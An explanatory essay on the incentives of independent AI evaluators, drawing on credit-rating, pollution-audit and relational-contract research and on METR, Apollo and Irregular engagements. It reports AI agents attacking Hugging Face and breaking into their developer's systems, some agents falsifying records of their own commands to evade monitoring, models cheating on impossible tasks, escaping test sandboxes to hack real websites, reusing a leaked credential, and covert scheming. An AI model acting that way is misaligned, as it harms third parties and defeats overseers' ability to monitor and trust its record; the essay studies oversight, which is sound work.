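A company that wants to sell bonds can ask several agencies how they would rate the bonds and hire the most generous. This practice, called rating shopping, encourages agencies to rate debt more highly than the risk warrants to win business, according to *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023).

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that shopping for ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Honest agencies make mistakes in both directions, but a company that chooses which rating to publish will tend to pick one that is wrong in its favour.

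AI developers could also shop for favorable evaluations. Suppose a model is dangerous and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A developer that hires one evaluator and publishes whatever it finds will get a clean report 20% of the time. If it hires three, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance of a clean one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Honest evaluators will disagree more about models that are harder to evaluate, so developers of those models have more to gain from shopping.

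The developer could do this only if it could suppress the other two reports, which an approval right would let it do. There is no public evidence that any developer has done so. Short deadlines also make it hard to commission several full evaluations before a release, though a developer could choose its next evaluator based on who was lenient last time.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their own auditors. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally, each factory hires and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

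The rules looked strict. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 factories a year. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could also disqualify a firm for filing inaccurate reports.

Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and interviewees said some reports sold for as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the area, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

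Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new system with the board's help. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. They chose about half at random to stay under the old rules. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
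- **Payment:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Repeat checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

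Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the factories under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot). In the repeat checks, 59% exceeded it.

The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously close to the limit. This table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of it:

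| Who took the reading | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checkers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely.

Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, audited factories under both sets of rules. These firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

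About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest. This makes sense, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the repeat checks and accuracy pay. Accuracy pay began a year later than the rest, so there is some evidence that it helped by itself, but not from a randomized comparison.

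The researchers also argue that the changes depended on one another. If auditors had earned more but faced no checks, factories could still have bribed them. If auditors had faced checks but factories had kept the right to choose them, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business. If the researchers had assigned auditors without raising the fee, the auditors could not have afforded to do the work properly.

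The Gujarat results are therefore good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for a central pool by itself. They also cast doubt on certification and auditor rotation, since the old rules already included both.

An AI evaluation can be harder to check than a pollution audit, because two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model is scheming, while a particulate reading is either right or wrong. But when an AI test has a definite score, repeat checks should be easier, because a second evaluator can run the same test on the same snapshot of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week.

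The larger difference is that a regulator had power over the factories. The pollution board approved the changes and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. It could also order a factory to accept an auditor and punish the factory for what the auditor found. Nobody can do either to an AI developer under a voluntary arrangement, so more honest reports might not make models safer, even though they made factories cleaner.

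### When bond issuers began to pay

Bond ratings offer better evidence about the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies originally charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and both agencies often rated the same bond.

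In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging issuers, after which S&P's ratings rose to match them. Since Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. It saved the issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. The increase occurred only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, which Jiang and colleagues used to identify where the conflict of interest was greatest. This makes payment a convincing explanation, because a general change in S&P's methods should have affected other bonds too.

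It is less clear that the higher ratings were worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. This may be because companies shared more information with agencies they paid. If so, AI developers might do the same, and an evaluator that a developer chose and trusted might be better informed and more generous.

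Competition between rating agencies may also inflate ratings if issuers choose among them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence on competition is therefore weaker than the evidence on payment. Still, whether a larger supply of AI evaluators makes them more independent may depend on who chooses among them.

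Having someone else pay can introduce a different bias. Investors who own a bond want its rating to stay high, and *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes evidence that investors' positions can bias the ratings they pay for. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Similarly, some donors fund AI evaluators because they fear a catastrophe, so those evaluators might have reason to emphasise danger, while evaluators paid by developers have reason to play it down. Publishing the evidence helps in both cases.

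### Would a pooled fund help?

Anthropic proposed pooled or state funding in a policy framework in June 2026, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Koivula and Tlaie published a more detailed plan a year earlier, in which each large developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

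An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The fund would set minimum standards for their experience and security. After a set period, it would reassign any assessor that worked with only one company to a different company. It would also give assessors a protected way to report interference and punish companies that retaliated.

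Like Gujarat, this plan takes both payment and selection away from the company under review, but it lacks the repeat checks that Duflo and colleagues considered essential to the package. The sums it would raise also look small now. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year through the Accenture partnership, at least four times the maximum the plan would raise from one company, although embedded teams do much more than test models.

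A pool would at least make evaluation less dependent on donors. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for an evaluation industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

Developers can leave a voluntary fund. If a developer thought the fund kept sending it evaluators who were too strict, it could stop contributing or refuse to let them in. Even developers that like the fund might wait for others to pay, since a trusted evaluation system would benefit the whole industry. Public money avoids this problem but makes evaluators depend on a government's budget and priorities.

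*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test of independence than who pays. An outside checker must be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even when working inside the company's building. METR meets the first condition. It only partly meets the second, because Anthropic can't veto its findings on risk but could end METR's access.

### Who else could choose?

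In a 2024 open letter, AI researchers asked companies to let independent reviewers handle applications from outsiders who wanted to test their models, partly to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators (DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024). The reviewers would have decided only who got access, so the proposal doesn't address who pays evaluators.

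A rule against all ties between evaluators and developers could exclude most of the people who can do the job. In a field such as biology or interpretability, a developer may have only two or three serious candidates, and many people in the field are connected. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

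Developers also object, reasonably, that they know best whom they can trust with secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn information worth billions to a rival, and random assignment would replace each team with strangers just as it had learned how the developer works. A harmful leak could also make the developer less willing to admit other evaluators.

A developer that rejects an evaluator as a security risk may really be worried about what it will find, and outsiders can't tell which reason is the real one. To address this, the developer could set security requirements in advance and accept any evaluator that meets them. Alternatively, an outside body could choose the evaluator and allow the developer a limited number of objections, like those lawyers have when selecting a jury.

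Suppose there are four qualified evaluators and the developer knows that one of them is lenient. If the developer chooses, it can pick the lenient one every time. If an outside body chooses at random, the lenient one gets the job 25% of the time. This rises to 33% if the developer can reject one candidate and 50% if it can reject two. Allowing one rejection therefore lets the developer exclude a candidate it distrusts without giving it much control over the result. This works less well with fewer candidates, and with only two, a single rejection lets the developer choose the evaluator.

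### Fixed terms and repeat checks

A fixed term would let a developer choose an evaluator it trusts but not dismiss it over a harsh report. In the earlier example, the auditor with four other clients stood to lose 100 by being harsh and 40 on average by being lenient. If the client can't dismiss it for the first four of the five years, the auditor risks only the last year's 20 by being harsh, so it does better to be honest.

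The appointment would have to be long enough to make a difference. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are much too short for that, although short pilots are sensible when neither side knows how the arrangement will work. The term should also be hard to renew, since an evaluator hoping for an extension has a reason to please the developer near the end. Even then, the evaluator may be lenient to win work from other developers. Gujarat's three-year limit failed to keep auditors honest, perhaps because a lenient auditor could find work at another factory.

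Repeat checks require less of developers than the other remedies. A developer could keep its chosen evaluator for sensitive work inside the company, while an outside body picks a second evaluator to rerun a random sample of the tests that have definite scores. The second evaluator would need access to the model but not to the company's messages, code or training methods. Duflo and colleagues warn that checks provide only weak incentives if the client still does the hiring, because the client may want a lenient evaluator anyway. Publishing the results of the checks would make a lenient evaluator less useful to the developer, since developers often hire outsiders mainly so that other people will believe the report.

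## How does the wish to be invited back affect evaluators?

METR takes no fees from AI developers, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to their models and free computing. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided these, and any of them could stop. The developers may also have a reason to treat METR well, because its name makes a report more credible.

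### Promises that no court enforces

A relational contract is an informal understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy note in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001) that informal agreements covered important gaps in even the 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers. Evaluators rely on similar understandings, such as the one that OpenAI would check METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential material.

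A relational contract can depend on things that only the two sides can see, such as whether a comment on a draft was a fair correction or an attempt to soften it. A court couldn't judge that, so each side has to want to keep its word. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, a party that breaks a promise gains once, but the other side never trusts it again and the two deal only at arm's length from then on. A party keeps its promise if:

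G ≤ (R − F) / r

G is the gain from breaking the promise, R is what the party gets in each period while the relationship lasts, F is what it gets in each period afterwards, and r is the interest rate, which measures how heavily the party discounts the future.

Suppose a developer gains 1 per period from its relationship with an evaluator and nothing without it, and the discount rate r is 25%. The future relationship is then worth 4 to the developer. It will keep an informal promise to allow publication if blocking a critical report would save it 3, but break that promise if blocking would save it 10. Informal promises are therefore least reliable for the most damaging reports, where a written right to publish matters most. Reuters noted that AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, so the sums involved may be very large.

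A decent alternative to the relationship also weakens the promise. If the developer could get 0.5 per period from short arm's-length tests, the relationship would add only 0.5 per period, or 2 in total. The developer would then block the report to save 3.

The model's main result is that ownership changes the temptation to break a promise. If the developer owns the findings, it can use them and give the evaluator nothing in return. If the evaluator owns them, it can still publish them. But ownership also gives a supplier a reason to make its product more valuable to others, because that improves its bargaining position. An evaluator that owned its findings might prefer tests that attract press coverage to tests that help the developer fix its AI model.

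Halac (2012) points out that it's often unrealistic to assume both parties know what their relationship is worth. METR, for example, can't be sure how critical it could be before OpenAI stopped inviting it back. Theorists have also found that when performance is a matter of opinion, the best informal contract ends the relationship after a poor performance. A developer that can't tell whether a harsh report is accurate or careless might therefore drop an evaluator whose findings were correct.

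### What a damaging report costs the evaluator

Suppose access to a developer's models is worth 1 to an evaluator in each period. The evaluator's discount factor is 0.8 (equivalent to an interest rate of 25%), so access in the next period is worth 0.8 today, access in the period after that 0.64, and so on. All future access is then worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or 4. If publishing a damaging report carries a 50% chance of losing that access, the evaluator expects to lose 2 by publishing, even though no money changes hands.

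An evaluator that values informing the public at more than 2 will still publish, but it can usually change the wording. If cutting one paragraph lowered the chance of losing access from 50% to 20%, the evaluator's expected loss would fall by 1.2, so it would cut the paragraph unless it valued it at more than that. This pressure tends to remove marginal criticisms and leave the central ones.

Better access increases the pressure. If the evaluator gets employee-level access worth 3 per period, its future access is worth 12, and the same 50% risk of losing that access means an expected loss of 6. Evaluators with the most access therefore risk the most by being blunt, unless the developer has given up the power to punish them.

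### What repeated dealing has brought

METR's work with Anthropic is the best evidence that an evaluator can be critical and still return. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the conclusion it drew about automated research. According to METR's list of its work, it then published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. One of the reviews covered the same section that METR had criticised in May. Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access during this period.

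Similarly, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic later had Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These cases show that developers don't always punish criticism, but neither is a severe test. METR's May review still agreed that the risk was very low, and Apollo objected to a snapshot that Anthropic was unlikely to release anyway. A developer might punish an evaluator that publicly called a finished model too dangerous to sell.

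An evaluator may also accept poor terms now in the hope of better ones later. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems for monitoring its AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had to work under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

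That expectation was partly justified. In November OpenAI signed METR up for an embedded assessment. Apollo and Transluce signed at the same time, and they are allowed to tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. But public pressure had grown a lot by then, so METR's patience may not have been the reason.

### What METR left out of its 2026 pilot

METR has been unusually open about how it adjusts its behaviour to keep developers willing to work with it. In its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. This reliance was one reason it let companies leave silently. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

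METR added that "in some cases we refrained from making an unflattering claim". It said that the omitted claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it stood by its claims and conclusions.

Cutting weak, marginal claims is normally good editing, but it biases a report if the evaluator applies a stricter standard to criticism than to praise. Suppose a draft contains ten doubtful claims, five favourable to a developer and five unfavourable. If the evaluator cuts four of the unfavourable claims and one of the favourable ones, the report makes the developer look better than the draft did, even though each cut was defensible. Readers can't check for this because they never see the draft.

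Avoiding comparisons has a clearer downside. Readers get little help in judging which of the four companies supervises its AI agents best, and a company with weak supervision is under less pressure to catch up. But the companies might have shared less if they had expected a ranking, and a ranking based on uneven information could have been unfair.

METR had little to gain by admitting any of this, so its account is good evidence that the relationships influenced its judgement. It is much weaker evidence of how large the influence was, because an evaluator cannot easily measure its own bias.

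### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed case is the investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation and how they changed. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models.

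OpenAI and the investigators agreed on 29 July to cover seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had published the day before in a proposal for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. METR found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible, which led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

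The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms.

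The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding that their records were incomplete. The most important records were transcripts, which show each agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full set of messages between agents arrived late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
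| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and explanations from staff | The transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages |

To check for gaps in the transcripts, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back to see a fuller set of transcripts.

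The investigators learned from the extra records, on their third visit, that some agents had succeeded in falsifying the record of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts. METR's report would have missed it if the investigation had ended after two days as planned.

The terms that METR describes did not oblige OpenAI to offer more days or records, so that offer came out of their relationship rather than the contract. OpenAI could hardly have promised the right set of transcripts in July, because its own investigation was still under way and neither side knew which transcripts those were.

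The formal terms may have helped, because OpenAI's right to redact made it safer to hand over unredacted transcripts. In a retrospective on twenty years of work on relational contracts, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy describe research on how formal contracts between firms might make it easier to adapt informally as events unfold. METR also had some leverage. On 3 August it offered to go ahead with the records it had, provided it could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted at first, because collecting everything would take time. But it then faced the prospect of a public report that the investigators had seen less than half of the activity, which may have encouraged it to provide more.

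METR acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting it in future also affected its judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the report. Its concern extended to developers other than OpenAI. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of losing one developer gives the evaluator an expected loss of 2. If the same report also made three other developers each 10% less likely to invite the evaluator, the expected loss would rise by 1.2.

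Even so, METR wrote that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope". The report's content partly supports this, because it is unflattering to OpenAI. It describes about 700 agents joining the attack, often while recognising that it was outside their task. One of the investigators was blunter in a personal post that week, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A personal post can make up for an institution's softened tone, but not for redacted evidence. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

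A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. The commenter said OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given after a plane crash to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline to invite it back.

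### What restrains the developer?

A relational contract works only if the developer also has something to lose. That may be its public reputation, and the evidence for this is moderately good. OpenAI's September promise of employee-level access followed a similar pledge by Anthropic, and Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings within days of the October dispute becoming public. ITPro reported OpenAI's November agreements the same week that California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control.

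The timing suggests that publicity and political pressure lead to concessions, though the timing alone isn't enough to separate their effects. There is less evidence that reputation makes developers keep their promises, since OpenAI's November terms, by thezvi's account, fell short of the September pledge.

Employees could also restrain a developer, since safety researchers who dislike how it treats evaluators can object or leave for a rival. Staff clearly make a difference once an evaluator is inside. For example, nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the Hugging Face investigators in some depth, at short notice and during a busy period. But the evidence that staff can change an evaluator's terms is weak. Criticism from the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired had no visible effect on the November arrangements.

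The developer also risks losing the benefit of being publicly associated with the evaluator. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's own account of the attack, mentions that METR and Redwood carried out a third-party assessment, so OpenAI evidently sees some value in the association. Evaluators protect their reputations too. METR, for example, corrected people who called its early work auditing.

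How much this restrains a developer depends on how easily it can replace the evaluator. Suppose METR's involvement is worth 1 per period to OpenAI and another respected evaluator's is worth 0.8. Without METR, OpenAI would lose 0.2 per period, or 0.8 in total at an interest rate of 25%. METR would lose the full 4, because nobody else can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models. A reader commenting on METR's report on the four companies likewise wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

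The numbers are invented and may understate how hard METR's name is to replace. There is very little direct evidence, because no prominent evaluator appears to have publicly refused to return to a developer over the developer's terms. Until one does, neither side can know how much a developer would concede to get an evaluator back.

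## What happens when one evaluator serves rival developers?

METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute have all tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that works for several developers depends less on any one of them. Sharing an evaluator also makes it easier to compare developers and pass on safety lessons. But one client's secrets may reach another, and two clients may need the same staff in the same week. Clients may also discourage comparisons, and one may buy the evaluator or gain influence over it.

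### More clients, more routes for a leak

Suppose an evaluator has four clients that pay it equal amounts. Each supplies 25% of its income, so it could probably survive losing one. Each client's secrets could leak to any of the other three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 routes, counting A to B and B to A separately. With n equal clients, each supplies 1/n of the income and there are n(n − 1) routes. The last column below assumes that each route has a 1% chance of a leak each year.

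| Clients | Income from each | Routes | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 4 | 25% | 12 | 11% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 56 | 43% |

Adding a second client does the most for the evaluator's independence and creates only two routes by which one client's secrets could reach another. Going from four clients to eight reduces each client's share of the evaluator's income by 12.5 percentage points and adds 44 routes. The 1% figure is invented. Real leaks also wouldn't be independent of one another, since a thief who broke into the evaluator's systems might take every client's secrets.

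The evaluator can remove routes without dropping clients. If it splits into two teams that share no information, each serving two of the four clients, only four routes remain and each client still supplies 25% of the income. But the split blocks lessons as well as secrets, so one team may repeat a mistake the other made a month earlier.

Money from outside the industry also reduces dependence, without adding routes. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits its total income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue. It has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, and it won't withhold a finding just to spare one company competitive harm.

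### What rivals gain from sharing

The incidents in Irregular's test environment illustrate both the benefit of sharing an evaluator and its main drawback. Anthropic told Irregular about the Claude incidents on 27 July 2026. According to OpenAI, Irregular notified it on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also got onto the internet and attacked a real website. OpenAI might eventually have found this in its own records, but the shared evaluator warned it within days.

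The same mistake also affected several clients. In one test, Irregular gave the target company a made-up name that turned out to match a real domain, and models from several clients attacked that domain. Meta and Google had incidents in Irregular's tests too, and Willison (2026) noted Google's disclosure that Gemini had hacked three companies. If each developer had used a different firm, one firm's mistake would have affected only one developer.

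Having several clients also delayed Irregular's own report. Irregular said it waited until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, so the slowest client could delay Irregular's publication of information that the others had already released.

Sharing an evaluator also makes results comparable across developers. OpenAI and Apollo Research built tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Because models from three companies showed it, it probably didn't come from one company's mistake in training.

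OpenAI then trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though the models may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being tested. The work was useful to the whole industry, but OpenAI, unlike its rivals, had helped build the tests. Comparing developers on tests that one of them knows well can easily favour that developer.

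LM Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study covered in BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*, accused the site of favouring large developers by letting them test many versions in private and withdraw the poor scores. The study found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. LM Arena denied treating anyone unfairly and said its policy on private testing had been public for some time. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete with those of the companies the study criticised.

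### Why evaluators avoid some comparisons

METR was cautious about comparing developers in its 2026 report on four companies because it wanted to stay on good terms with them. Confidentiality is a separate reason for caution. Under METR's rules, staff may say that it found one developer's model better than another's at a type of task. But outside official communication, METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer has a model close to doing something, because someone who has used unreleased models can give away a secret this way even without naming anyone.

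Even when one evaluator tests rival developers' models, readers may not get enough information to compare them. In July 2026, the UK institute ran models from OpenAI and another developer on the same simulated networks and found 19 cases in which they went beyond what the test allowed. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved the other developer's models. OpenAI's account gives these figures but doesn't name the other developer. It also omits the number of test runs for each model, which readers would need for a fair comparison.

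During these tests, Sol also used a credential that the other developer's AI agent had left where anyone could find it. The credential was a token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. As far as OpenAI's account shows, Sol learned nothing valuable about the other company. But evaluators usually worry about staff carrying information between clients, and this connection was between the clients' models.

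### Two developers paying for the same week

In *Common Agency* (1986), B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied what happens when several principals try to influence one agent. Each principal offers the agent a reward without coordinating with the others, and the agent chooses what suits it best given all the offers. The principals usually want different things, and each one's offer affects what the others get.

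Suppose developers A and B each pay for one week of an evaluator's time. A week spent on one developer's own concerns is worth 10 to that developer and nothing to the other. The evaluator could instead spend a week on something that helps both, such as a better way to check that its test systems are cut off from the internet. That week would be worth 8 to each developer.

| What the developers pay for | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
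|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay for their own concerns | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A pays for its own concerns, B for shared work | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Both pay for shared work | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by paying for its own concerns. The same is true for B, so both do this and get 10 each, although they could have had 16 each. The evaluator does what its clients pay for, and the shared work doesn't get done.

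Bernheim and Whinston showed that separate offers needn't cause this waste. If the agent doesn't mind an uncertain income, and each principal can base its payment on everything the agent does, the agent may choose the action that is best for all of them together. For example, A could offer to fund the shared work only if B did too. But an evaluator normally keeps its work for each developer secret from the other, so neither can easily make such an offer.

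Donors can fill part of this gap, and an evaluator that takes no fees can choose to do the shared work itself. METR takes no fees, but developers can still influence what it studies by offering access for the questions that interest them. A developer might open its records for a study of its own monitoring system but see little benefit in helping METR build a test that mostly exposes weaknesses in other developers' systems.

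Each client also wants fast results for its own model, which Irregular's short turnarounds provided. If Irregular had spent an extra day checking the test systems, every client would have benefited, but one would have had to wait longer for its results.

### When everyone needs the same people

Demand for evaluators comes in bursts, because one company's failure can create work for them at another. In late July 2026, METR already had three people working at OpenAI, one on its monitoring systems and two on the Hugging Face attack, when Anthropic announced it was talking to METR about reviewing its own incidents. Anthropic had looked for those incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure.

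Releases can coincide too, especially if a developer hurries to keep up with a rival. Suppose an evaluator has ten qualified testers, and a thorough evaluation takes eight of them a week. It can evaluate two developers' models thoroughly if they are released in different weeks, but if they are released in the same week, it can only assign five testers to each, or eight to one and two to the other. It could hire six more testers, but they would have less to do in quieter weeks.

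An evaluator that serves rival developers has to decide which model gets priority. It might choose the riskier one, but it might also favour the client that pays more or gives better access. Readers who see only that one report is less detailed than another won't know which of these reasons explains the difference.

Embedding evaluators with one developer makes it harder to move them to another. Apollo Research has committed six people to OpenAI for four months. If a rival developer finds something alarming during that time, Apollo can't easily send the same team there. More funding would help only slowly, because new employees need the right skills and have to earn the developers' trust.

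### Do shared suppliers leak?

No evaluator is publicly known to have passed one AI developer's secrets to another. In other trades, companies worry enough about leaks to change whom they hire. John Asker and Alexander Ljungqvist found in *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (2010) that large American companies tended to avoid issuing shares and bonds through investment banks that served their rivals, but only in industries where firms compete strategically and would benefit from knowing one another's plans.

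Asker and Ljungqvist got a better test from bank mergers, because a merger can leave two rivals sharing a bank when neither chose to. These companies were more likely to switch banks, so habit or being in different cities is less likely to be the only reason rivals use different banks.

Daniel Aobdia found a similar pattern among auditors in *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice* (2015). Rivals were less likely to share an auditor when they had more valuable information to protect. Many rivals still share an auditor because four firms audit most large listed companies.

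These choices show that companies fear leaks, but takeovers offer stronger evidence on whether information passes between clients of the same auditor. In *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues found that the buyer and target shared an auditor in nearly a quarter of the public acquisitions they studied. Buyers paid significantly lower premiums in those deals, which suggests they may have learned something useful about the target. But Ye Cai and colleagues concluded in *Common Auditors in M&A Transactions* (2016) that a shared auditor led to better deals by reducing uncertainty. Both could be right, because the same information can help two companies make a sensible deal and help the buyer get a better price.

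Mariagiovanna Baccara's *Outsourcing, Information Leakage, and Consulting Firms* (2007) presents a theoretical model in which companies decide how much to invest in research and whether to outsource work, knowing that a contractor may leak what it learns. Suppose, for example, that hiring an outside evaluator is worth 5 more to a developer than doing the work itself, and a leak would cost the developer 50. Hiring is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 10%. If the evaluator works inside the company and could leak secrets worth 500, the chance has to be below 1%.

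A developer has fewer evaluators to choose from than a company has banks. If only two or three organisations can test for scheming, the developer can't insist on one that no rival uses. It can instead do the testing itself, limit what the evaluator sees, or demand stronger safeguards.

### Keeping staff apart

Reuters reported that a bar on embedding at two developers at once was under discussion, but didn't say whether it would apply to individuals or whole organisations. The distinction matters because a bar on organisations would stop embedded evaluators from comparing developers and leave each evaluator dependent on a single client. METR evidently didn't accept such a bar, because it signed up for embedded work at OpenAI a month after Anthropic gave METR staff employee-level access.

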